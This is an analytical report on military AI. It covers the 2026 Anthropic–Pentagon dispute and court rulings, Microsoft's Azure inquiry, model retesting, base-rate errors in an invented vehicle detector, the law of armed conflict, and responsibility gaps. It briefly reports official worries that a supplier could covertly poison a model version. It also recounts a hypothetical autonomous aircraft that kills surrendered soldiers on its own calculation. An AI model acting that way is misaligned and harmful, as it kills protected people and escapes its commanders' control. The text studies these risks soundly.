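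Throughout this time, a usage policy limited what the military could do with the model. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or check whether users followed it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second lawsuit, states that, to the company's knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to the limits when it began using Claude Gov. The brief was written to argue Anthropic's case, but the California court treated the main facts of this history as undisputed.

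According to Defense One, reports in early 2026 indicated that the Pentagon had planned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with the help of Claude. Before the end of February, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor that supports military operations about the use of Claude in an operation. The court record does not identify the executive or the operation, or give the reason for the question. The executive may have doubted that Claude could do the task, doubted that the task was lawful or moral, or had some other concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

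Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, gave this question as one of his reasons for calling the company a security risk. Asking the integrator is one of the few ways a supplier can learn how its product is used when it cannot see that use itself. If the executive was asking an engineering question, Michael was treating ordinary diligence as a reason to distrust the company. His complaint makes more sense if the executive was hinting that Anthropic might object.

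### The dispute over usage limits

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

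The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Michael called the limits an "operational veto". He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Hegseth told Amodei in February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto.

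Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

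The limits on unsupervised targeting and on surveillance need different defences. Whether Claude can choose targets reliably without supervision is a technical question, and its developer has relevant evidence. Permitting "all lawful uses" does not settle that question, because a model can perform a lawful task badly. The argument about surveillance is partly technical too, but it is mostly about what the law ought to forbid. A developer has no special authority on that, so the Pentagon had a stronger case there when it said Congress should decide.

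If Michael reported the telephone call accurately, it is the hardest part of Anthropic's position to defend, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic denies asking for any approval role. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and treated the call as an offer to make exceptions to that policy.

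### The designation and the war

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. He also said he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation.

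The war with Iran began the next day. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude in the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The department was therefore relying in combat on a supplier it was about to call hostile.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of its designation later that day. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products to be removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

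In the memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then argued that the real danger was Anthropic secretly "poisoning" a new version of the model. That is possible in principle, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to the models that replaced it.

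According to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), Amodei later said in a Bloomberg interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He also said the Minab strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Amnesty accused him of being quick to shift the blame.

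If Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, he must have taken the second point from Pentagon policy or from what officials said. It is probably true, since the policy requires a person to select every target and several officers normally handle each one. But it settles only whether the strike broke Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare. A person can make the final decision based on a wrong summary, and the developer would want to know about that to correct the model.

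### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that an open disagreement over contract terms was not such a risk. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

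The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case, which falls under a 2018 supply-chain security law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, two of the three judges dwelt on how unpredictable such models are. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work."

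On 25 September those two judges ruled for the Pentagon. They held that it had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The 2018 law covers anyone who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean simply to arrange, operate or control, so the supplier's motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

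The courts disagree partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also disagree about free speech itself. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. Going into December, the designation under the 2018 law therefore still stood, while Judge Lin had struck down the designation under the other law.

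Suppliers have learned that asking questions can hurt them. Judge Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions", but Anthropic had to sue to establish that, and it lost its other case. A cautious company lawyer might now advise engineers not to ask an integrator what the military is doing with their model. Employees of other AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of the technology.

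### Retesting a replacement model

The Pentagon set a deadline for replacing Claude because of a dispute over terms, before anyone had shown that another model could do the same work. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Cameron Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran. The 180-day deadline passed at the beginning of September, with some classified work still to be moved.

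A developer cannot patch a language model in the way that it patches ordinary software. It trains a new model, and the customer swaps the whole thing. The Pentagon's evaluators try each new model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. A change of supplier gives them more to check than a new version from the same company, and parts of the surrounding system need testing again even though nobody has altered them:

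- **The command's own tasks.** A model that does well on general tests may still confuse two Iranian ship classes or misread the date format in an old database.
- **Connections to other software.** The integrator wrote instructions and filters to suit the old model's habits. If the new one puts its doubts in a separate field that the display leaves out, users will see only the confident part.
- **Refusals.** Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that its commercial models may decline. A replacement may refuse different requests, or refuse nothing at all.
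- **The people.** Users have learned which of the old model's answers to double-check.

Suppose evaluators keep 1,000 real questions with known answers. The old model gets 50 of them wrong and the new one 30, so the new one is more accurate overall. But if the old model got only ten of those 30 wrong too, the new model fails on 20 questions that the old one answered correctly. Experienced users will tend to trust it on those 20. Evaluators can find such questions by comparing the two models' answers one by one, but they need the old model or its saved answers to do so. Removing every trace of the old supplier would make this harder.

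Changing the language model does not alter the databases, satellite imagery or image detectors, so they do not need a full retest, but evaluators should still check what the new model does with their output. A contractual dispute does not reduce the testing needed, and it may deprive evaluators of their best source of advice, the old model's supplier. Amodei offered to help with the move, but there is no public account of whether the Pentagon asked Anthropic's engineers where Claude tended to go wrong. Their answers would matter for any intelligence summaries Claude had written that were still in use.

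Michael told Vincent and other reporters that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Neither remark is a measure of accuracy. He also said that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. He was right, because with several available, the Pentagon can drop one that fails or falls behind. But a command that uses two models for six kinds of task has 12 combinations to test, and must repeat six of those tests whenever either supplier releases a new version.

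### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft could see more of its military customer's activity than Anthropic could, because it ran many of the computers itself. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, it published the results of an inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft said that it and an outside firm had found no evidence to date that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

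In August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered a second inquiry. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's subscriptions.

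The inquiry relied on Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages. It did not examine the contents of the unit's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith credited The Guardian with sources who had information that Microsoft could not obtain. The first inquiry's "no evidence" therefore meant little more than that Microsoft had found nothing in the places it was able and willing to look. Yet in September, once the newspaper's reporting had shown it what to look for, Microsoft confirmed some details from its own records, such as how much storage the ministry was using and where.

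| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial version of Claude | Signs of harmful use, as it happens | Some requests, as they happen |
| Microsoft's cloud, used by a foreign military | Subscriptions, bills and amounts of storage, but not the contents under its privacy terms | The whole service |
| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Only what users or integrators choose to report | The supply of future models |
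| Microsoft software on a customer's own servers | How customers use it is out of view | Mainly future sales and support |

### Does a supplier need to see?

The argument for giving suppliers more information about how their systems are used has three premises: whether a system is fit depends on what people use it for, the developer knows the model's limits best, and the developer cannot see how people use the system. Together, these are supposed to show that nobody can judge whether the system is fit.

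The first premise is true. Patriot was suited to a few hours' work in Europe, but not to running continuously for four days at Dhahran. The second is only half true. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where Claude failed Anthropic's tests, but a command that has tried Claude on thousands of its own secret records knows more about how Claude handles them. The third is true of Claude Gov and partly true of Azure.

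Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. The military knows how it uses the model, and the developer can tell it the model's limits without learning anything secret. The argument needs a further premise, that this knowledge doesn't reach the people who need it. The studies of machine-learning teams found that it often doesn't, but people can correct this, and the supplier may not need to see how the military uses the model for them to do so.

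The state can do its own testing, as people who think suppliers need no view of operations usually point out. The Pentagon tests every new model from Anthropic, and it can use secret data that most of the company's engineers will never see. But its testers are at a disadvantage if they don't know where to look. Suppose a model garbles positions written in an unusual format that appears in one request in 2,000. A test of 300 randomly chosen requests has about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one in that format (1 − (1,999 ÷ 2,000)³⁰⁰). If the developer has already noticed the fault and mentions it, a tester can write ten such requests in a few minutes.

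So the state's testing is a good answer to the argument as long as developers disclose what they know. It is a weaker answer for faults the developer hasn't noticed, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for a developer to list every limit. The developer needs some idea of the task to know which limits to mention. A general description would often be enough, such as "merging old and new records about the same building", without the country or the target.

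A supplier could also have employees with security clearances watch the system in use and tell their colleagues what to fix. Clearances alone are not enough. Anthropic had cleared staff and a cleared facility, but it told the court that it still had no "direct visibility into how the model is being used". Cleared staff also need access to the system in use, and monitoring it has to be part of their job. They may be unable to explain to colleagues without clearances why a change is necessary, though they can sometimes reproduce a fault with invented data. Palantir has cleared former officers at Central Command's headquarters, but some users there reportedly still expected Maven to catch old records.

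The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. This is right as a principle about who commands the armed forces, but seeing how a system is used is different from controlling it. Anthropic had usage limits in its contract but no way to see whether the Pentagon kept to them. A supplier could also see every error without having any say in operations.

Still, the objection has some force, because a supplier that knows how its system is used can act on that knowledge. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli unit after it learned more about what the unit was doing. Many people will think Microsoft was right, but a defence ministry will notice that a supplier which could see part of a customer's work was also able to stop it. The obvious protection is for the ministry to run a copy of the software on its own computers, where the supplier cannot switch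 it off. But then the supplier cannot see how the software is working unless the ministry agrees to report errors.

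## How defensible steps can add up to an unlawful attack

A developer that cannot see how the military uses its product can still report an honest test result. People in other organisations may then rely on that result, each for a good reason, and end up attacking civilians. The detector and numbers in the following example are invented.

### An invented detector

A company makes software that looks for military vehicles in drone footage. The software flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. An analyst cannot tell from these rates alone how likely a flagged lorry is to be military, because that also depends on the proportion of vehicles in the area that are military.

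| | Test set, half military | Town, one in twenty military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Correct flags (90% of military vehicles) | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong flags (5% of other vehicles) | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900 ÷ 950 ≈ 95% | 90 ÷ 185 ≈ 49% |

The detector works equally well in the test set and in the town. A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 18 (90 ÷ 5). In the test set the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1. In the town they start at 1 to 19 and rise only to 18 to 19. For 95 per cent of flags in the town to be correct, the company would have to cut the share of non-military vehicles wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to about a quarter of 1 per cent. Patriot's false alarms over Iraq had the same cause, since most of what flew there was friendly.

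The 95 per cent now passes through four pairs of hands:

1. The developer tests on equal numbers of military and other vehicles, because it needs plenty of examples of each. It reports that 95 per cent of flags were right and describes the test set in an appendix.
2. The integrator repeats the test on the same images, gets the same answer and prints "95% reliable" beside every flag on the screen.
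3. An operator sees a flagged lorry at a depot in the town. Nothing in the picture contradicts the flag, so she reports a military vehicle, 95 per cent certain.
4. A legal adviser, who is no engineer, asks how sure the operator is. He hears 95 per cent, considers the danger to people nearby and advises that the commander may attack.

Each of them could defend what they did. If the commander attacks 20 flagged vehicles in the town, expecting one mistake, about ten will be civilian. The adviser's weighing of harm to bystanders against military advantage is also wrong, because that advantage is only about half as likely to exist as he thought.

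Nobody in the chain had both facts needed to see this. The developer knew how often the detector wrongly flagged a civilian vehicle, and an intelligence officer could have estimated how much of the town's traffic was military. The developer would have done better to send the 90 and the 5 instead of the 95, because the 95 applies only to the test set, while the other two figures also apply in the town if the vehicles and the light are similar.

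A second check could have justified the attack. If another sensor were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, a flag from both would raise the odds that the vehicle was military to 324 to 19, a probability of about 94 per cent. A second person looking at the same picture would add much less, because whatever caused the software to classify a flour lorry as military might well mislead the person too.

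### What is known about Maven's accuracy

In 2024 journalists reported that Maven had correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. AFCEA, a military technology association, reported that the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the Maven Smart System a "C" that year and said officials would welcome anything better.

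A figure like 60 per cent could mean the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. For the invented detector in the town, those two figures are 90 and 49 per cent. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, which is clearly a figure of the second kind.

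Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. Early in the war in Ukraine, she said, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, and recovered only after the military had gathered satellite images of Russian tanks and suppliers had retrained their models. She said accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. Maven's error rates got worse in new settings, so the invented example understates the problem by assuming that its detector kept the same error rates when it moved to the town.

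Manson also said the Maven team had struggled to judge whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84 per cent figure may therefore not hold for analysts in general.

More recent public accounts mostly describe speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that performance has improved dramatically but gives no accuracy figure. *The Maven Program*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, quotes the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2025 on an 80 per cent improvement in the models' latency, or delay. The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated how the agency integrated Maven, but Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* and its single recommendation are classified.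 Maven may well be much more accurate now than in 2024, but the public cannot check.

Even with a current figure for the detector's accuracy, commanders would need to know what share of the vessels in the area are hostile. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an argument she has heard from people in the military about a war in the Pacific. Commercial ships would have had time to leave a section of sea, so commanders could treat everything left in it as hostile and tolerate errors they would not accept in a city. The arithmetic supports this argument if the ships have left. If 95 of every 100 remaining vessels were hostile, the invented detector's flags would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. But most of that certainty comes from assuming that the other ships have left, and a fishing crew without a working radio might not know it was supposed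 to leave.

The people who check the flags also have less time for each one than before. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them. CSIS notes that the 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024. If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day, the increase would cut their time per target from about 14 minutes to under three. Kraus quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

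### A lawful mistake or a violation?

Killing civilians by mistake is not always unlawful. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The test is what the attackers did and what they could have known beforehand. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, set out what it involves:

- **Information.** Commanders must use what is reasonably available, which includes what they could reasonably have obtained as well as what they had.
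- **Good faith.** They must take steps to check that their information is accurate and reliable.
- **Certainty.** They need as much as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. A headquarters attacking a fixed target at a time of its choosing has to be surer than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

A court or investigator would then ask what a reasonable military commander would have done in the same position. Commanders need not test software themselves and may rely on other people's expertise, provided it is reasonable to do so.

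Suppose the lorry at the depot was carrying flour. In one version, rockets are being launched from the town and the commander has a few minutes to act. Months earlier, he had asked the integrator whether the 95 per cent figure held in towns, and the integrator wrongly confirmed in writing that it did. His staff check their other information, and it fits. This is probably an honest and reasonable mistake, and the attack is lawful although it kills a civilian.

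In another version, the depot is on a list for the next day and a drone is available. Staff could watch the lorry for an hour, or ask the intelligence officer how many civilian lorries use the depot, but they act on the flag alone. That attack probably breaks the duty to verify, because the checks were easy and staff had time to do them.

If someone had also told the staff that the detector often failed in towns, the violation would be more serious. Sari and Evans argue that attacking on a system's output without enough reassurance that it meets the legal standard is "no better than flipping a coin". In the invented town, the odds are close to even. They add that such an attack may be indiscriminate, which the law forbids separately, and that some indiscriminate attacks are grounds for inferring that the attacker was aiming at civilians. The UN mission's finding on the Minab school strike,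 which the United States rejects, also depended on the attackers' awareness of a risk.

The law gives no figure for how certain an attacker has to be. Sari and Evans point out that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. But 0.49 seems too low, because the lorry is then more likely to be civilian than military, and an attacker who lacks a minimum level of certainty has to presume that it is civilian. A commander who knew the true figure could not lawfully attack on the flag alone. Whether the attack is lawful may therefore depend on whether he was told the figure.

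Sari and Evans work through a similar case from a set of "AI Ethics Playing Cards" that a British government defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander follows a system's recommendation to order an urgent strike, but the data or analysis about civilian movements is flawed and the strike does excessive harm. The card describes this as a "tragic outcome" and notes that the system did not highlight its uncertainties. Sari and Evans agree that it should have, but they argue that poor design does not reduce the commander's duties, and that he broke the law if he had no clear idea why the system recommended the strike and ignored other available information.

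They say such a commander can comply either by relying on the software, if it can meet the legal standard, or by having his staff review its output. They worry that reviewing everything would slow targeting to human speed and defeat the purpose of the software. That may be right for a system that recommends whole courses of action, but it is less of a problem for a detector. In the invented town, staff would have to examine 185 flagged vehicles instead of 2,000, less than a tenth of the work, but they would miss the ten military vehicles that the detector did not flag.

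### When ignorance excuses

The rule about information a commander could reasonably have obtained is meant to keep him from benefiting by not asking for the true figure when knowing it would make an attack unlawful. Ignorance excuses him if he could not have learned the figure, for instance because a company concealed a failed test, but not if a short question to the integrator would have revealed it and there was time to ask.

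Many cases fall between these. The operator in the invented chain had no reason to suspect that a figure printed on an approved system might be wrong for her town. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes people in this position as applying the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test. It would be unfair to blame her for not knowing statistics, but a headquarters that uses a detector every day can be expected to have someone who does, and to have that person ask what the test set contained. Whether the commander's reliance was reasonable depends partly on whether the headquarters had arranged this and whether he knew if it had.

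Human Rights Watch also argues that an armed force that chooses a fast, AI-assisted way of fighting should not be able to plead that it had no time to take precautions. The organisation campaigns for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI, and governments may not accept its reading of the law. Military considerations affect which precautions are feasible, and speed has real value against a launcher that is about to fire. The argument is much stronger for a planned attack on a fixed site.

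The same reasoning can be applied to missing information, although Human Rights Watch does not take it that far. A defence ministry that buys software under a licence that gives it no access to the test results has helped to cause its own ignorance. An officer who inherits that licence may have a good excuse for not knowing the results, but the ministry's excuse is weaker, particularly if another of its offices already had the missing information.

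### What a weapons review can catch

States have a procedure for finding some of these problems before anyone uses a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. A reviewer may conclude that a weapon is lawful only under certain conditions.

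More than 170 states are bound by Article 36 as parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 count cited in Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States and Israel are not parties but conduct reviews anyway. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think it arguably does. Buchan takes a middle position. He argues that every state's duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but that Article 36 requires more because it also applies during development and covers the rest of international law.

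Reviewers are lawyers who need a good grasp of how a system works, how its makers trained it, what the tests found and what effects it is likely to have, though Buchan does not expect them to be engineers. The companies hold much of this information, so reviewers may have to consult them. A commander reviewing a new weapon in the field may have nobody to ask. Even the developers cannot always explain why a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, acts as it does.

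For the invented detector, a reviewer would need to know the makeup of the test set from the developer, the wording on the screen from the integrator and the likely places of use from the military planners. With all three, the reviewer could approve the detector on the condition that units confirm its flags by other means wherever fewer than a third of the vehicles are military. Where at least a third are military, at least 90 per cent of flags are right, because a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 18, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into 9 to 1. This condition is almost as simple as an order to restart Patriot every eight hours, except that someone would have to estimate the share of military vehicles.

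A software update can invalidate the review. Suppose a new version finds 98 per cent of military vehicles instead of 90, but wrongly flags 10 per cent of other vehicles instead of 5. On the balanced test set, it classifies 94 per cent of vehicles correctly, up from 92.5, and the developer announces an improvement. In the town, however, the share of flags that are correct falls from 49 to 34 per cent (98 ÷ 288). The reviewer's condition is now wrong as well, because a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by less than 10.

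Assaad and Dorsey argue that one review before deployment is no longer enough for software that changes, and that states may need to review it repeatedly. Reviewing every minor fix in full would overwhelm a small legal office. A developer could instead report the two error rates with each version, and the lawyers could review the software again if either rate had changed by more than an agreed amount.

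A military can also start using a system for something its review didn't cover, without any change to the code. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and say it should trigger a new review. One of their examples is Maven, which moved from video analysis to targeting. But even an up-to-date review has limits. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate possible targets, could in principle have passed one, and that the problems came mostly from how the military used them, including the speed and the number of targets.

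Decision-support systems may never reach a reviewer. Sari and Evans argue that software which only informs a commander's decision is not a weapon, because it does not inflict harm directly, and not a means of attack, because weapons work without it. They add that it is not a method of attack either, because it does not determine how force is delivered. They would classify the software differently if other units struck the targets it nominated with no decision in between, because automatic selection would then be part of how that side fought.

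This distinction is difficult to maintain in practice. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to support Ukraine, told Manson that he agreed Maven was a weapons system, according to Kraus. The officer who accepted one detection after another was formally making a decision each time. If that decision has become a reflex, there is a stronger case for treating the software as a method of warfare and reviewing it. American policy raises the same question of definition, because it requires a review when the Pentagon acquires "weapons or weapon systems".

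### Telling companies what the law requires

Sari and Evans, both at the University of Exeter, want the UK Ministry of Defence to work out what the law of armed conflict requires of particular kinds of AI and to tell companies while they are still designing. They argue that by the time a lawyer reviews a finished product, changing it may cost too much.

The section on legal and ethical questions in JSP 936, the ministry's main directive on military AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The directive tells developers to get their own legal advice, which is reasonable for a company's own obligations, such as patents and contracts. But a start-up with no lawyers cannot determine how the United Kingdom interprets its duty to verify targets, and even a large firm's lawyers could only guess.

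British reviewers normally first see a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it. But companies increasingly build military AI with private investment and then offer it for sale. Anduril says "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". Article 36 does not apply to a company working on its own, and it does not forbid even a state from developing a weapon it could not lawfully use. If the ministry discovers a legal problem late, it can pay for a redesign, restrict the product so heavily that it is hardly worth having, or abandon it. Sari and Evans fear that the ministry will be tempted to stretch the law instead.

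Companies have some reason to design for the law without being told to, because customers will not buy a product they cannot lawfully use. Investors weaken this incentive by pressing for speed. Palantir accepts a responsibility to ensure that its customers' obligations inform what it builds, but Sari and Evans observe that this falls short of promising that the product will comply.

They suggest that the military lawyers who carry out Article 36 reviews should also advise companies. The team already offers early guidance inside the ministry, but it has no mandate to support industry and its capacity is stretched. The suggestion makes sense because few others know the subject as well, but the lawyers would then review products they had helped to shape. After its experience with the Nimrod's safety case, the ministry should want someone else to carry out those reviews.

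Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar case to governments in general. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods, and write testable requirements before inviting bids. They also say states must be able to test suppliers' claims independently. In the invented chain, the integrator repeated the developer's test on the developer's images. An independent test on traffic like the town's would have shown straight away that the 95 per cent figure did not hold there.

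The strongest objection is that nobody can write legal judgement into a specification. The rules are general because war is unpredictable. A soldier who is a lawful target stops being one as soon as he clearly surrenders. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh deaths against military advantage, which have no common unit. Sari and Evans accept most of this, and say it is impossible to list in advance all the circumstances a system might meet. A published threshold could also do harm. If the ministry required 95 per cent of flags to be right, the invented detector would pass on its balanced test set, and an operator in the town might take the pass as permission.

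The objection defeats any specification of which attacks are lawful, but it has much less force against a specification of what the software must show the person who decides. A ministry can require a supplier to report the rates of missed targets and wrong flags as separate figures for each kind of terrain it has tested in. It can require the display to show how old a record is, and forbid a single reliability figure that ignores where the operator is. It can also rule out some uses altogether, such as using software to choose people to attack if it cannot recognise a surrender. Engineers can build and test to these requirements without knowing any law.

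The operator assessing the lorry at the depot would then have seen that the detector wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 20, and that the supplier had never tested it in a town. She might still have reported the lorry as military, but the legal adviser would have had a reason to ask how many civilian lorries used the depot.

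## Moral responsibility when many organisations contribute

Suppose the commander does attack the lorry at the depot, killing the driver and burning a load of flour. It is hard to say who deserves the blame, since the developer, the integrator, the operator and the legal adviser could each defend what they did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The same difficulty arises when the contributors work for different companies and agencies.

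Moral responsibility is separate from criminal and civil liability, which courts decide by their own rules. It has two forms that are easy to confuse, blame and answerability. People who deserve blame did something wrong, and others may fairly resent them for it. Being answerable for a harm means owing an explanation, and perhaps an apology or repairs. A father whose small son breaks a neighbour's window is answerable for it even if he did nothing wrong himself.

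### Many hands and machines that learn

The problem of many hands can arise without any AI. In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the disaster to mistakes by three companies, BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Thompson (2017) lists some of them in *Designing Responsibility*. Managers approved pipes that were riskier than their company's own standards allowed, Halliburton cemented the well by a method with known flaws, and Transocean skipped a certification that might have revealed the faults. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge.

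Ordinary software can raise the same problem. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software injured and killed patients in the 1980s. It cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed four barriers to accountability in computing: the problem of many hands, "bugs", the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

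A responsibility gap occurs when someone should be answerable for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn create such gaps. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator can control the machine because the manual describes how it will behave. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules during use, so the manual goes out of date. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it.

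Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because its software calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers could neither predict nor control this decision. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

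A learning drone that one inventor designed, trained and launched alone would raise no problem of many hands, but if Matthias is right, there could still be a responsibility gap. Patriot's failure at Dhahran raised the problem of many hands but not Matthias's gap, because several organisations contributed to it and the software followed fixed rules. Minab looks more like Dhahran, because the wrong entry was in the database before Maven processed it.

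Matthias's argument applies best to machines that learn during use. It applies less well to a model that stays fixed after delivery, because testers can examine the same model that operators will use, even if they cannot try every input.

### The argument that nobody is to blame
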